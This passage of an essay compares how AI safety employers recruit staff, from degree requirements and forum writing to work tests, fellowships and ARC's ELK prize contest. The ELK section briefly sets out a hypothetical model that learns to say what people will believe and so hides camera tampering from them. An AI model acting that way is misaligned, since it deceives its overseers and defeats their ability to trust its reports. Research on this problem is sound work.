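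A commenter called Melvin thought this meant doing a lot of MIRI's kind of work for free before MIRI would consider an application. He noted that the people MIRI wanted could easily get jobs paying $500,000 or more at a large technology company. Another commenter, Froolow, found no workshop listed since 2018 and only two MIRIx groups in the United Kingdom. Terence Tao, the Los Angeles mathematician whom several commenters wanted MIRI to hire, seemed to be six hours by car from the nearest group. Froolow proposed paying a search firm $50,000 to $100,000 for each hire.

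MIRI's defenders answered that university departments demand far more, since they expect degrees that can take a decade. One critic replied that established scientists already have those degrees, so MIRI was asking them for something extra for a slim chance of a job. Another added that rigorous posts on the Alignment Forum qualified a person for only one employer, unlike a computer science degree, which many employers accept.

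Each side was right about different people. For a 22-year-old choosing between a five-year PhD and six months of writing about alignment, the writing is a much smaller commitment, even if it doesn't lead to a job. A senior researcher already has the PhD, so the writing would be extra work. At Melvin's figure of $500,000 a year, six months of full-time unpaid work would cost that person $250,000 in lost salary. If one in ten such candidates got a job, the ten together would give up $2.5 million for each post filled.

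But the critics probably exaggerated the time required. One compared the process to a six-month unpaid internship, but MIRI's workshops took days, and a serious technical post takes days or weeks. MIRI had also paid for travel to its workshops, which Froolow did not know. A researcher with a good idea might have finished everything on the list in a month or two of part-time work.

Froolow's objection about dates is harder to answer. If MIRI required a workshop and had none scheduled, willing applicants could not qualify, even if this route was much cheaper than a degree.

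Several people argued that money could not solve the problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, said that MIRI had plenty of money but that research was hard to measure, so every extra person took up the scarce time of someone who could judge the work. He also asked why strangers did not already send MIRI useful proofs in the hope of a six-figure salary. A reader replied that he might have applied if he had known anyone was offering one. The lack of such applicants is therefore weak evidence of what money could do.

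Another defender thought a search firm would fail because the right people do not stand out on LinkedIn, and said small attempts to train students had mostly produced researchers who needed too much help. A former MIRI recruiter said instead that MIRI had put only half-hearted effort into recruitment, mainly because it lacked strong managers.

Weak management is a good reason not to hire many people quickly, but it doesn't justify a hiring route that especially deters established researchers. Spence's point about missing applicants implies that MIRI could not tell from its own experience whether senior mathematicians were unsuited to its problems or had read the advert and gone elsewhere. MIRI could have found out fairly cheaply by trying a few of them, on a salary from the first day.

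### Governance and communications hiring

In its advert for a *Technical Governance Researcher*, MIRI says it moved away from technical alignment research in summer 2023. The governance team has no formal degree requirement. On the team's *Careers* page, MIRI encourages early-career researchers to work with its staff through outside programmes, including MATS and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. These programmes let MIRI's staff observe a junior researcher for weeks or months.

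MIRI advertised an on-site job on its communications team in Berkeley at $80,000 to $160,000 a year. The role was to try new ways of presenting MIRI's ideas in 2026, after the success of a book by Soares and Yudkowsky. A popular blog or forum portfolio is a more direct sample of this work than of a Haskell programmer's. Even karma might be informative here, since an employer that wants to reach the public has a reason to care how many readers liked an applicant's writing.

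The governance team also planned a research fellowship for early 2026. In *Announcing* (2025), yams, peterbarnett and colleagues wrote that one of the fellowship's main goals was to find full-time staff, and that the application would take 45 to 60 minutes. The advert, *Research Fellow, Technical Governance Team*, offered $1,200 a week for eight 40-hour weeks, or $9,600 in total and $30 an hour. Fellows would choose a project during an opening week in Berkeley, with flights and housing provided, and spend the other seven weeks working on it, mostly from home.

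The fellowship still lets MIRI watch people work before hiring them, but it has a published length and pays fellows from the start. Candidates no longer have to write for months without knowing whether anyone at MIRI will read what they write. The hours are still a barrier for people with full-time jobs.

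## What Redwood Research and the frontier laboratories say they look for

MIRI was short of new ideas in 2022 and suggested that most applicants who could not supply them try Redwood, which wanted engineers. Redwood and the safety teams of the frontier laboratories mainly run experiments on machine-learning models, so they ask applicants about programming far more than about writing. Anthropic tells applicants to show a good blog post, but Redwood and Google DeepMind do not. None of the three mentions karma or Alignment Forum membership in its 2026 careers page or safety advert.

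Job adverts are weak evidence of how employers choose whom to hire. Employers write them to attract applicants, and can leave out criteria they apply later or list skills they don't require. Anonymous interviews with hirers are a partial check, because interviewees have less reason to make a job sound open to everyone.

### Redwood Research

In its 2021 advert, Redwood Research described itself as an applied alignment research group and listed its vacancies, starting with those for which it most wanted applications. The general text covers the research, leadership and office but doesn't mention degrees or writing. Redwood described the individual jobs on separate pages, so the omission is weak evidence of what it looked for in applicants.

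Redwood's staff were more specific in a public question session that October. They wanted infrastructure engineers who could build various web systems quickly and well. Some people qualified without much professional experience because they had done a lot of Python and web programming as a hobby. The staff advised most others to look for a job that would use the same skills, such as general back-end work at a start-up, preferably one that used machine learning.

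Redwood was therefore willing to accept a hobby in place of a career for one engineering job, but it didn't say the same about leading research. When a participant asked about its researchers' track records, Redwood mentioned a colleague who had worked on GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) and on several OpenAI alignment projects, and added that others had published machine-learning papers. It cited former employers and publications, as most research groups would, even though it didn't think its projects depended on having the very best machine-learning researchers.

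The next spring, Jessica W and billzito (2022) posted *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles (Operations and Technical)* on LessWrong. Redwood Research mainly wanted operations staff, at a range of experience levels, and linked to its technical vacancies separately. The post's general text again has no criterion for degrees or writing.

Redwood has become more definite about the importance of motivation. In the 2021 session, Thomas could not say what fraction of an alignment organization's technical staff needed to understand and care a lot about existential risk, and could imagine it being 10% or 90%. On its 2026 careers page, Redwood puts a deep interest in AI safety first, followed by communication and collaboration. For technical jobs, it then lists experience with machine learning and software engineering.

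Redwood Research's *Member of Technical Staff* advert from the same year gives examples of the engineering, such as running many AI agents in parallel. It has no degree requirement. A job board that reposted it shows "3+ years" of experience, but the board may have added this itself.

Redwood asks for "communication" but not specifically for writing. Its technical staff think about how AI systems might cause harm, analyse countermeasures and communicate the results, so a good forum post on one of these subjects would be a fair sample of the work, and a clear paper or talk would be equally suitable.

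### Anthropic

In July 2025, Anthropic's careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, advised applicants under the heading "We value direct evidence of ability" to begin their résumés with any independent research of interest, an "insightful" blog post or major open-source work. Anthropic kept the advice almost word for word on its 2026 page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, but changed "insightful" to "thoughtful".

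No other careers page or safety advert from a frontier laboratory gives public writing such prominence. But Anthropic doesn't name LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, and a post on a personal site would count equally. The advice is also for applicants to the whole company, most of which does not work on safety, and it concerns the résumé, which helps recruiters decide whom to interview. In the technical interviews that follow, candidates write code in a shared online environment, so a writer who cannot program would gain little from the advice.

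Anthropic changed its wording on degrees more than its wording on blog posts. In 2025 it said it did not require a PhD or earlier machine-learning experience, although it expected such experience for some roles. In 2026 it said it cared about what applicants could do, "not where you learned to do it". On both pages it reported that about half of its technical staff had PhDs and about half had joined with no machine-learning experience. It described the number of colleagues who never went to college as "several" in 2025 and "plenty" in 2026. The round figures may be identical because the mix of staff stayed the same or because Anthropic did not count again.

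Anthropic also tells people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will do better in the interviews and have just as much influence afterwards. In 2025 it said that its applicants fell into two distinct groups by engineering and research experience, and that it had designed its interviews around this split. Everyone it hired got the same title, "Member of Technical Staff".

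Andy Jones, an Anthropic employee, explained the reasons for this in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021). Once GPT-3 existed, safety researchers could run experiments on a capable model instead of only predicting what might go wrong. But the experiments needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of custom code, and few people in AI safety had practised that kind of engineering. Many good engineers still thought that at research laboratories, researchers had the ideas and engineers tidied up the code, so they applied for research jobs and did badly in interviews designed for researchers.

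Jones suggested that engineers ask themselves whether they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in it. If they could, he said, the major safety laboratories wanted to interview them immediately. His only firm requirements were that a person be a great software engineer and easy to get on with. Caring about AI safety and being comfortable with machine-learning papers were on a list of desirable extras, and several of his colleagues had at most one item on the list.

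Jones's second test was to ask people he met for their thoughts on AI and the future, hoping for a careful answer. A reader objected that, as an interview question, this would favour fluent talkers over good programmers. Jones replied that he meant it only as a question for engineers to ask themselves. Another reader asked whether Anthropic would want a great engineer who doubted that the alignment problem was real, and Jones said yes.

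Like a good forum post, an accepted change to a well-known library is public and needs no employer's permission, and knowledgeable strangers have checked it. It is the better work sample for an engineering job because it closely resembles what Jones and his colleagues did all day, which is why he chose it as a test.

### What the share of PhDs reveals

Even if half of the technical staff have PhDs, that doesn't show how much a PhD helps an applicant get hired. Judging that requires knowing what share of applicants had PhDs, not just how rare PhDs are in the general population.

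Suppose 1,000 people apply for technical jobs and the employer hires 20 of them, 10 with PhDs and 10 without.

| PhD holders among 1,000 applicants | PhD holders hired | Others hired | PhD holders' rate ÷ others' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 of 100 (10%) | 10 of 900 (1.1%) | 9 |
| 300 | 10 of 300 (3.3%) | 10 of 700 (1.4%) | 2.3 |
| 500 | 10 of 500 (2%) | 10 of 500 (2%) | 1 |
| 800 | 10 of 800 (1.3%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 0.25 |

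If a fraction *p* of applicants and a fraction *q* of hires have PhDs, the ratio in the last column is *q*(1 − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *q*)]. When *q* is one half, this reduces to (1 − *p*)/*p*, which depends only on the fraction of applicants with PhDs. Anthropic gives no figures for applicants on either page.

Even the ratio would not show how much weight recruiters put on the degree. Suppose that, in the first row, 50 of the 100 PhD holders and 50 of the 900 others can show a strong piece of independent research. A recruiter who ignores degrees and hires one in five of the people with such research will hire 10 from each group. PhD holders will then be hired at nine times the rate of everyone else, although the degree played no part in the decisions. Conversely, a recruiter might prefer the PhD holder in every close contest and still hire both groups at the same rate, if the applicants without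 PhDs were generally better engineers.

An employer could measure how much a degree matters by hiding it from half of the people who read applications and comparing their choices with those of the other half. Figures for current staff are weaker evidence, because they include founders and people hired years ago under different standards, and leave out everyone who has resigned.

The shares do rule out a strict PhD requirement across all of Anthropic's technical jobs. Individual teams could still come close to having one.

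### Research engineers and research scientists at DeepMind

DeepMind's safety team once stressed the doctorate more. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike, then at DeepMind, said the technical safety team would love to hire more people with "a machine learning PhD or equivalent experience". He recommended the degree to those who could get one because people with that background were the hardest for the team to find.

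Four years later, several researchers argued on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether DeepMind was still stricter than its rivals. A user had asked on 6 April 2022 whether any AI safety laboratory would hire self-taught machine-learning engineers. One person replied that Redwood, Anthropic and OpenAI's safety team had all done so, but that DeepMind had a reputation for caring more about credentials.

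Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, did not know where this reputation came from. He said DeepMind would happily hire a self-taught person as a research engineer, though probably not as a research scientist, and he thought other laboratories were similar. DeepMind's interviews tested skills, but it had too many applicants to interview them all, so it might be rejecting some self-taught engineers before they could show what they knew. DeepMind would interview anyone Shah himself thought was worth interviewing. He gave an example of a blog post that would have been enough to get its author an interview.

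Buck Shlegeris, then Redwood's chief technology officer, understood that DeepMind did not hire research scientists without PhDs and restricted its research engineers more than other places did. Shah called the first claim basically true, although the formal requirement was a PhD in a technical field "or equivalent practical experience". He disputed the second because he could name two safety research engineers who were leading research projects at the time.

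Beth Barnes, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, agreed with Shlegeris. She knew research engineers at DeepMind who had found it difficult to lead projects because of their job grade. She also knew of someone without a PhD who had left Google Brain, then separate from DeepMind, partly because it was restrictive, and later led a team at OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies had also hired people without an undergraduate degree. Her own bad experiences at DeepMind had ostensibly been about her lack of a PhD, but she conceded that a lack of research ability could explain them too. Shah wanted to hear more about these cases, because the details she had given fitted both her view and his.

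Shah attributed the pattern to experience. He argued that people with PhDs were usually better at leading research, and that if he assigned roles on merit alone, he would expect most project leaders to have a PhD. He expected the same at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, pointed out that DeepMind could let some research engineers lead projects and still restrict them more than other employers did. OpenAI made no official distinction between research engineers and research scientists, while DeepMind had separate career ladders with different expectations. Shah still thought a single grade would produce much the same outcome with the same people.

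Shah and Ngo agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what would happen to someone without a PhD who was as good at research as the scientists. Shah's account explains the average well and may be right about most research engineers, but Ngo's point matters for the exceptions. A manager choosing someone to lead a project has to notice an engineer whose job grade suggests a supporting role, and the engineer may have to ask for work that a scientist gets by default. Two counterexamples and a handful of anecdotes are too few to show how often this happened.

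### DeepMind's advert of July 2026

DeepMind's safety team has since moved towards a single role. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) describe the job as "member of technical staff", although they expect some people to lean towards engineering and others towards science. This is how the team thinks of the job, and Google may not have merged the two career ladders. If it has, Shah's 2022 prediction implies that PhD holders would still lead most projects.

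The team wants people who believe advanced AI might come soon and could threaten humanity, take initiative under uncertainty, and put the team first. Some jobs depend more on engineering, so not every applicant needs to be an experienced researcher, but every researcher has to be a fairly skilled engineer. Farquhar and Shah set no degree requirement and do not mention publications, blog posts or forum writing.

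Farquhar and Shah strongly encourage applicants to write two new paragraphs for the team to read alongside the CV, one on why they would be a good fit and one on why they want to work with the team. They ask for blunt language and real reasons, and warn that the reader dislikes jargon. They find it especially hard to judge from a CV whether an applicant shares the team's aims, so people whose previous jobs had no obvious connection to extreme risks from AI need to explain why they want to change direction.

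A forum portfolio could help most with this last problem. A paragraph about one's motives is a poor signal by Spence's condition, because an applicant who wants the salary can write it almost as easily as one who fears extinction. Three years of posts on AI risk would be far harder for the first applicant to write than for the second. Nothing in the advert suggests that the team looks for such posts, but an applicant who has them would be wise to put them on the CV, where Farquhar and Shah want people to highlight whatever is relevant to their criteria.

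DeepMind's interviews seem to depend less on taught knowledge than they once did. In a 2022 hiring round, applicants learned that the whole company used the same technical interviews, with factual and theoretical questions on mathematics, statistics and machine learning. Recent graduates in these subjects would have had an advantage. In 2026 the safety team starts with a short interview for which practice helps little. It lets candidates use AI coding agents in every engineering interview and expects most of those who choose not to use them to fail. Later interviews cover a range of topics, which might still include theory.

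DeepMind's safety team does not ask for forum writing, but it does look for applicants on the forums, and Google DeepMind also posted the 2026 advert on the Alignment Forum. That forum's *Hiring* page lists an earlier DeepMind advert for applied interpretability researchers and adverts from smaller alignment groups such as Timaeus and Conjecture. Jones and Redwood's staff recruited through LessWrong. People who read these sites hear about jobs early and learn what each team believes, even if they have never posted. Some of the apparent value of taking part may come from this information, which an employer would never record as a reason for hiring someone.

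### The case for a PhD

Employers that don't require a PhD may still find that their best researchers have one. Adam Gleave, who runs the alignment research organization FAR AI, thought newcomers to AI safety undervalued the degree. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (March 2024), he argued that it was usually the best preparation for becoming a research lead, someone who generates and filters research ideas and decides how to respond to the results. He had finished his own PhD at Berkeley two years earlier.

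His main argument is that doctoral students get feedback on their ideas faster than people working alone. Testing an idea by experiment can easily take six months, so a person working alone might find out whether ten ideas work in five years. An experienced supervisor can often see at once whether an idea is promising, so a student who proposes one a week gets about 250 judgements in the same period, along with the reasons for them. Students can also learn to predict the opinions of other professors and senior students. Doctoral programmes provide three to five years of funding and considerable freedom, and the pressure to publish teaches students to write for people other than colleagues and LessWrong readers.

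Gleave thought the alternatives to a PhD were usually worse preparation for research. Independent researchers rarely find a mentor who can spare even an hour every two weeks, which he considered the minimum for most people. Research engineers learn faster than PhD students how to run experiments, but they often work on other people's ideas. He listed Redwood among the non-profits that tended to have a fixed agenda and junior staff with limited capacity to mentor. He also noted that most research leads at the industry laboratories seemed to have PhDs.

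He did not recommend the degree for everyone. Most jobs in AI safety call for other preparation, and a PhD teaches students little about which results matter for safety. An engineering job at a top safety non-profit probably beats a PhD in a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety. The degree also looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within five years.

One reader on LessWrong objected that many doctoral programmes taught bad methods and obscure writing and sometimes encouraged fraud, so almost any other job would be better than a PhD under a poor supervisor. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such supervisors, but said that even an ordinary programme drills people in using a baseline, repeating runs with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals, and that AI safety researchers without this training often left these out. A reader with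 a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience doubted that students spent even 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programmes. Another reader thought five years as a research engineer probably taught research skills better than most PhDs.

Readers also disagreed about whether a PhD takes too long. One pointed out that someone who expects transformative AI "within ten years" must allow that it could arrive next year, before a student had contributed anything. Another answered that research need not be useful in every future, and that if a PhD triples the quality of someone's work and halves the time left to do it, the person still achieves one and a half times as much. That argument depends mostly on the factor of three, which was a guess.

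Gleave knew many people who had become good researchers despite poor supervisors, but he acknowledged that the admissions process might have selected people who would have done well anyway. This possibility matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to spend five years on a PhD, but less to an employer, because the degree is equally informative whether the university trained the candidate or selected a good one.

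One reader replied that DeepMind was the only industry laboratory that required PhDs, and that it had been loosening the requirement. Another answered that, as far as they knew, DeepMind had only ever required PhDs for research scientists. A third said that OpenAI and Anthropic often hired people with only an undergraduate degree, and occasionally people without one, but that these recruits typically had some earlier experience in research, machine learning or other work.

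An OpenAI employee with no undergraduate degree described teaching themselves machine learning and publishing papers before joining the company, but warned others against generalizing from an unusual career. Together with Ngo's and Barnes's remarks, these replies suggest that OpenAI treated the degree as optional between 2022 and 2024. They do not show what its safety teams have required since then.

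On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader explained why employers find it hard to choose researchers without relying on credentials. Employers can look for signs of competence such as well-cited papers, use standard tests, or have an expert judge the candidate's ideas. New researchers have few papers, and the reader knew of no quick test for research talent comparable to a programming interview. That leaves expert judgement, but experts judge best in their own area and may overlook good work outside it. Gleave added that busy people will not study an unfamiliar idea without a strong sign that it is promising.

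### What hirers told interviewers

MATS Research has twice interviewed people across the field about the staff they need. In the winter and spring of 2024, it held anonymous interviews, lasting 30 minutes to two hours, with 31 people, including senior researchers, organization leaders and funders. It sorted researchers into three types and reported how employers could recognize them.

| Type | Main strength | Evidence that MATS or its interviewees suggested |
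|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Runs experiments quickly and chooses the next one well | Papers or code contributions for the time spent; speed on a programming test |
| Connector | Develops original ideas that link theory and experiment | Conversations with several experts, usually over weeks |
| Amplifier | Manages people and projects and communicates well | Management experience |

Safety teams at the frontier laboratories had a long backlog of experiments, so they wanted experienced Iterators most. Nearly all of their jobs required very strong software development skills. Organizations with 10 to 30 staff prioritized Amplifiers. Few employers wanted more Connectors, and one interviewee complained that many "idea guys" did not have very good ideas. Most employers would still have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record of influential ideas.

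A long forum post about the nature of AI risk mainly shows the abilities of a Connector, and in 2024 employers already had more aspiring Connectors than they could use. A post that reports a well-run experiment is better evidence of the skills the laboratories wanted. Most interviewees trusted extended conversation to identify Connectors, though a few thought programming scores or general intelligence tests could also work.

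Readers criticized the categories. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team said that its most important vacancy was for managers and that research engineers mattered more than MATS had implied. A MATS author answered that each manager lets a team take on five to ten more researchers, so a team can need managers most urgently but still need more Iterators than anyone else. Another reader compared asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Such a survey largely misses people who would found new organizations.

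In late 2025, MATS Research held 23 interviews, mostly with people in technical roles, at organizations it chose from its own knowledge of the field. The interviewees still preferred researchers who could run experiments on an existing agenda. They thought research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and plan projects of a sensible size, was the hardest skill to develop. Some teams at the frontier laboratories said AI agents had completely changed how they worked, and that senior engineers used these agents better than junior ones, who often accepted bad code. This fits DeepMind's decision to test people with their coding agents switched on.

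The adverts and the interviews agree about engineering, but none of the adverts mentions how heavily hirers rely on trusted colleagues to vouch for candidates. Shah's remark that his recommendation could get someone an interview suggests that personal endorsement already mattered at DeepMind in 2022.

MATS does not list blog posts, forum posts or karma among the useful signals in either report. It published summaries rather than transcripts, so a few interviewees may have mentioned them. But if many hirers had relied on them, MATS would probably have mentioned that in two reports about how to recognize talent. Forum writing may still affect hiring indirectly, because a respected colleague can first come across a candidate by reading a post.

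Demand for ideas may also recover. Most of the technical organizations in the 2025 interviews expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more routine experiments. When a reader asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally done so.

*New talent is coming to AI safety*, a separate study, draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 with organization leaders and people who work on recruiting and developing talent. It is therefore better evidence of what applicants experience than of what employers want.

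## Work tests, paid trials and fellowships

The hirers MATS interviewed trusted people they had already seen at work. An employer can learn some of the same things about a stranger by setting a task or paying for a trial. Several alignment organizations publish descriptions of how they do this, including the length of each step and sometimes the pay. These descriptions are stronger evidence than a list of desirable qualities, because employers spend money or staff time on each step. However, they describe the intended process, and staff may have made exceptions for particular candidates.

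### METR, the Alignment Research Center and FAR AI

METR, a Berkeley non-profit, measures what frontier AI models can do without human help. Its *Research assistant* advert, which closed in January 2024, was for a remote job paying $108,000 a year. The advert described one to three work tests and one or two interviews. The first test often took less than an hour, and METR paid for any test it expected to take two hours or more. The last step was usually a trial of a few weeks.

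METR has since shortened the trial. Its process now usually includes some combination of a code screen, one or more take-home tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and an in-person trial of about two days. METR covers travel and lodging and pays for the tests and the trial, subject to visa and other restrictions. In a recent advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR states that it evaluates applicants "primarily through work tests" and can be flexible about the trial.

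The vacancies listed by METR (2026) still include a general form from January 2023 that describes a trial of one to four weeks. METR does not say why it changed the trial in other adverts, but a short trial suits people who already have good jobs. It now offers technical staff $285,548 to $503,116 a year, presumably to attract such people. Neither of its 2026 technical adverts lists a degree, though one requires eight years' experience with cloud infrastructure.

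The Alignment Research Center (ARC), from which METR split off, does mathematical research on how to get honest answers from AI models. In early 2022 it had two researchers and wanted one or two more. *ARC is hiring!* described a two-hour remote interview followed by a day on site. ARC preferred to add a longer trial but accepted that this was not practical for everyone. It welcomed people with no research background who would enjoy proposing algorithms and finding counterexamples to them. ARC told prospective applicants on the Effective Altruism Forum that it could almost always rule out an algorithm without an experiment, so its staff worked mainly with pen and paper. This meant that a day on site could closely resemble the job.

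By the summer of 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had added a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer-science puzzles to its hiring process. It had replaced the long interview with a 30-minute non-technical call and kept the day on site. ARC paid candidates for their time when it could arrange to. *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* also advertised visiting posts of one to three months, which ARC would use to assess people for permanent ones. ARC expected to keep about half of the visitors. Only people with "a legible research track-record" were likely to get a permanent post directly.

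The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has relied more on long trials since then, while METR has relied on them less. ARC now recruits mainly for visiting posts of about ten weeks, and most of its team joined that way. It sets a much higher bar for anyone who wants to skip the visit. In 2025, ARC's *Researcher (expression of interest)* lowered the share of visitors expected to stay on to between a third and a half.

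ARC in effect accepts a long trial in place of a research record. It expects half or more of its visitors not to stay on, which implies that the earlier puzzles and day on site leave a good deal undecided. Some of those visitors will leave by choice, though, and ARC has published only its expectations here, not counts of who stayed.

FAR AI, which Adam Gleave runs, has changed its procedure least. It first advertised for research engineers in 2022. A later version of that advert, *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)*, describes a 90-minute programming test, two one-hour interviews and a paid trial of one to two weeks. FAR AI had 12 staff at the time and has since grown to more than 40. In its newer *Research Engineer* advert, the test takes 72 minutes and the trial lasts up to a week.

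The *Senior Research Engineer* advert adds a short screening call and keeps the trial at one to two weeks. A bad senior hire does more damage because the person will mentor others and lead projects, but senior engineers are also the most likely to have a job they would have to leave for the trial. In all three adverts, FAR AI offers to look for another way to test candidates who are unavailable for the trial. It suggests previous jobs and open-source contributions as evidence of engineering experience, as well as academic publications for the less senior role. It does not mention blog or forum posts.

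### What a trial shows that a post cannot

A reader of a finished post cannot tell whether it took the author a week or six months. During a trial, the employer knows when the candidate started and can see how much they get done and what they do when their first approach fails. Stamina also matters in some jobs. METR's research assistants, for example, had to read large numbers of AI agent transcripts and note each mistake. A trial of a few weeks would show whether a candidate stays careful after many days of this work.

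A supervisor can also watch how the candidate responds to criticism. If the supervisor points out that an experiment lacks a baseline, the next experiment will show whether the candidate has learned to include baselines or only fixed that one result. An author's replies to critics on a forum provide some of the same evidence, but the author chooses which critics to answer and can take days to reply. Working together also shows whether a person asks for help after an hour or after a week, and whether colleagues can use their code.

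When candidates work on site, the employer also knows who did the work, whereas the best idea in a forum post may have come from a language model or a friend who read the draft.

Posts are still the better evidence of how someone chooses problems, because in a short trial the employer usually sets the task.

### Costs and exclusions

Suppose an employer has 50 promising candidates and pays them $50 an hour. A senior researcher needs half an hour to grade each test and five hours a week to supervise each candidate on a work trial.

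| Step | Pay per candidate | Pay for all 50 | Senior staff time for all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hour test | $200 | $10,000 | 25 hours |
| Two-day trial | $800 | $40,000 | 100 hours |
| Two-week trial | $4,000 | $200,000 | 500 hours |
| Ten-week visit | $20,000 | $1,000,000 | 2,500 hours |

These figures leave out travel and the value of the candidates' work, which may be considerable over ten weeks but is close to nothing over four hours. Even so, a small organization could not supervise 50 people for two weeks, so it has to use short tests to narrow the field to a handful. Most rejected candidates therefore never reach the trial, where the employer would learn most about them.

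How much a candidate gives up for a trial depends on its length and their circumstances. A two-day trial takes two days of leave, while a two-week trial can use up most of an American employee's leave for the year. A ten-week visit usually means resigning, and at the rates ARC expects, the visitor has at least an even chance of having no permanent post there afterwards. Students on summer break, people between jobs and people with savings give up far less. Remote trials would help parents and carers, but the employer would be less sure who did the work.

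Immigration rules can exclude people from a trial even when they could have taken the job. METR cannot always pay a foreign candidate for a trial, though it can probably sponsor a visa for a technical recruit and, as a non-profit, avoids the annual lottery for the main skilled-worker visa. Anthropic sponsors visas for many permanent employees but not for its research fellows, who must already have the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

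People on long trials may also be unsure where they stand. According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an anonymous 2023 critique, Redwood's research team had 15 members at its peak, including people on work trials. One commenter recommended that Redwood make its expectations for trials clear, and that it tell people it let go that hiring is noisy and they might do well elsewhere.

### Bootcamps and fellowships

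Redwood Research's machine-learning bootcamp, MLAB, was mainly a course, but it also let staff watch possible recruits write code for three weeks. Redwood ran it in January 2022 with Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind LessWrong. In *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, Redwood said it expected to invite about 20 people and offered to cover all their expenses. 28 people took part, programming in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week.

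Redwood hired three of the participants and offered a job to a fourth, who took one outside alignment. It also hired three of the teaching assistants, according to its *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment*. Redwood therefore made offers to 14% of the 28 participants, but about two-thirds of the participants were students who could not start work immediately. If all four offers went to the other nine or so, Redwood made offers to more than 40% of those available. For the second bootcamp, applicants took online tests and then talked to a member of staff, and Redwood strongly favoured people who wanted to work on alignment. If it chose the first group similarly, many of them were good prospects before they arrived.

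The Anthropic Fellows Program is closer to an explicit trial. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered four months of full-time research at $3,850 a week in the United States (about $65,000 over 17 weeks), plus roughly $15,000 a month for computing. Applicants go through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. They need a strong technical background and fluency in Python, but no previous research experience. The same advert includes Anthropic's standard terms for permanent jobs, which require at least a bachelor's degree "or equivalent experience".

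Anthropic does not guarantee its fellows a job, but more than 40% of those in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer. That share is close to the rough estimate for Redwood's bootcamp and within the range ARC expects for its visitors. A trial is most useful at about these odds, because it would rarely change the decision of an employer that expected to hire nearly everyone or nearly no one.

Redwood no longer advertises a bootcamp on its careers page. It directs people who want a fellowship to MATS and Constellation's Astra Fellowship. Constellation also runs a shared office in Berkeley where staff from Redwood, MIRI and ARC have worked, and it handles applications for Anthropic's fellowship. Fellows who work there may meet people from several possible employers over lunch, so they can make a good impression on people other than their own mentor.

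MATS has long presented itself as a route to these employers. For its winter 2022 cohort, the programme, then called SERI MATS, offered scholars $6,000 for completing remote training and then $16,000 for completing a period of research in Berkeley. It expected them to look for work at organizations such as Redwood, ARC, MIRI and Anthropic, or to continue in academic or independent research.

Some MATS placements now closely resemble an employer's trial. According to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* page, scholars with ARC work in its Berkeley office and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. MATS tells applicants for the winter 2026 cohort that most of these scholars take on several projects and some have more than one mentor. Several projects give ARC a fairer view of a scholar than one would, since a single project can fail for reasons unrelated to the person doing it.

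Applicants have to get into a fellowship before a mentor there can vouch for them, so those without credentials still need some earlier evidence of ability.

### The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

In January and February 2022, ARC ran an open contest on its main research problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The problem is how to train a model to answer a question honestly when it has the information to do so. For example, suppose a model predicts what a camera will record, and someone replaces the camera's view with a convincing fake. The model may be able to detect the fake even though a person watching the screen sees nothing wrong. If people reward the model for answers they believe, it could learn to predict what they would think, and so never report the tampering.

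The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that could handle every counterexample ARC had published. A strategy won a prize if ARC had to think of a new counterexample to defeat it, so entrants did not have to solve the problem. ARC invited people to ask questions, however basic, and offered brief verdicts on rough outlines. Unlike forum voters, its judges were specialists applying a published standard, though they had the final say.

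The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. Holden Karnofsky, who was ineligible for a prize because he sat on ARC's board, submitted proposals that would have earned $15,000. He estimated that they took him 20 to 30 hours. If every proposal took 25 hours, the 197 would have taken about 4,900 hours, and the prize money would average $56 an hour, about what a paid work test offers. However, 141 of the proposals earned nothing.

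The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted its ELK contest to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and at least one winner later joined ARC. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists Jacob Hilton as winning $10,000 for one proposal and sharing $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another. By the summer of 2023 he was one of ARC's three permanent theoretical researchers, but he had already done machine-learning research at OpenAI, so ARC might well have hired him without the contest. Sam Marks, who won the largest first-round prize, $20,000, later joined Anthropic and became a mentor for its fellows, though his case doesn't show that the prize led to the job either.

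Contest judges see only the finished text, so, like readers of a post, they have trouble telling whose idea it was. David Dalrymple won $5,000 for a proposal he had made before the contest. He thought he would have been about half as likely to have the idea without reading a comment by Scott Viteri, so he suggested that ARC give Viteri a quarter of the money, and he believed that ARC did. ARC would probably not have known about Viteri's influence if Dalrymple had not mentioned it.

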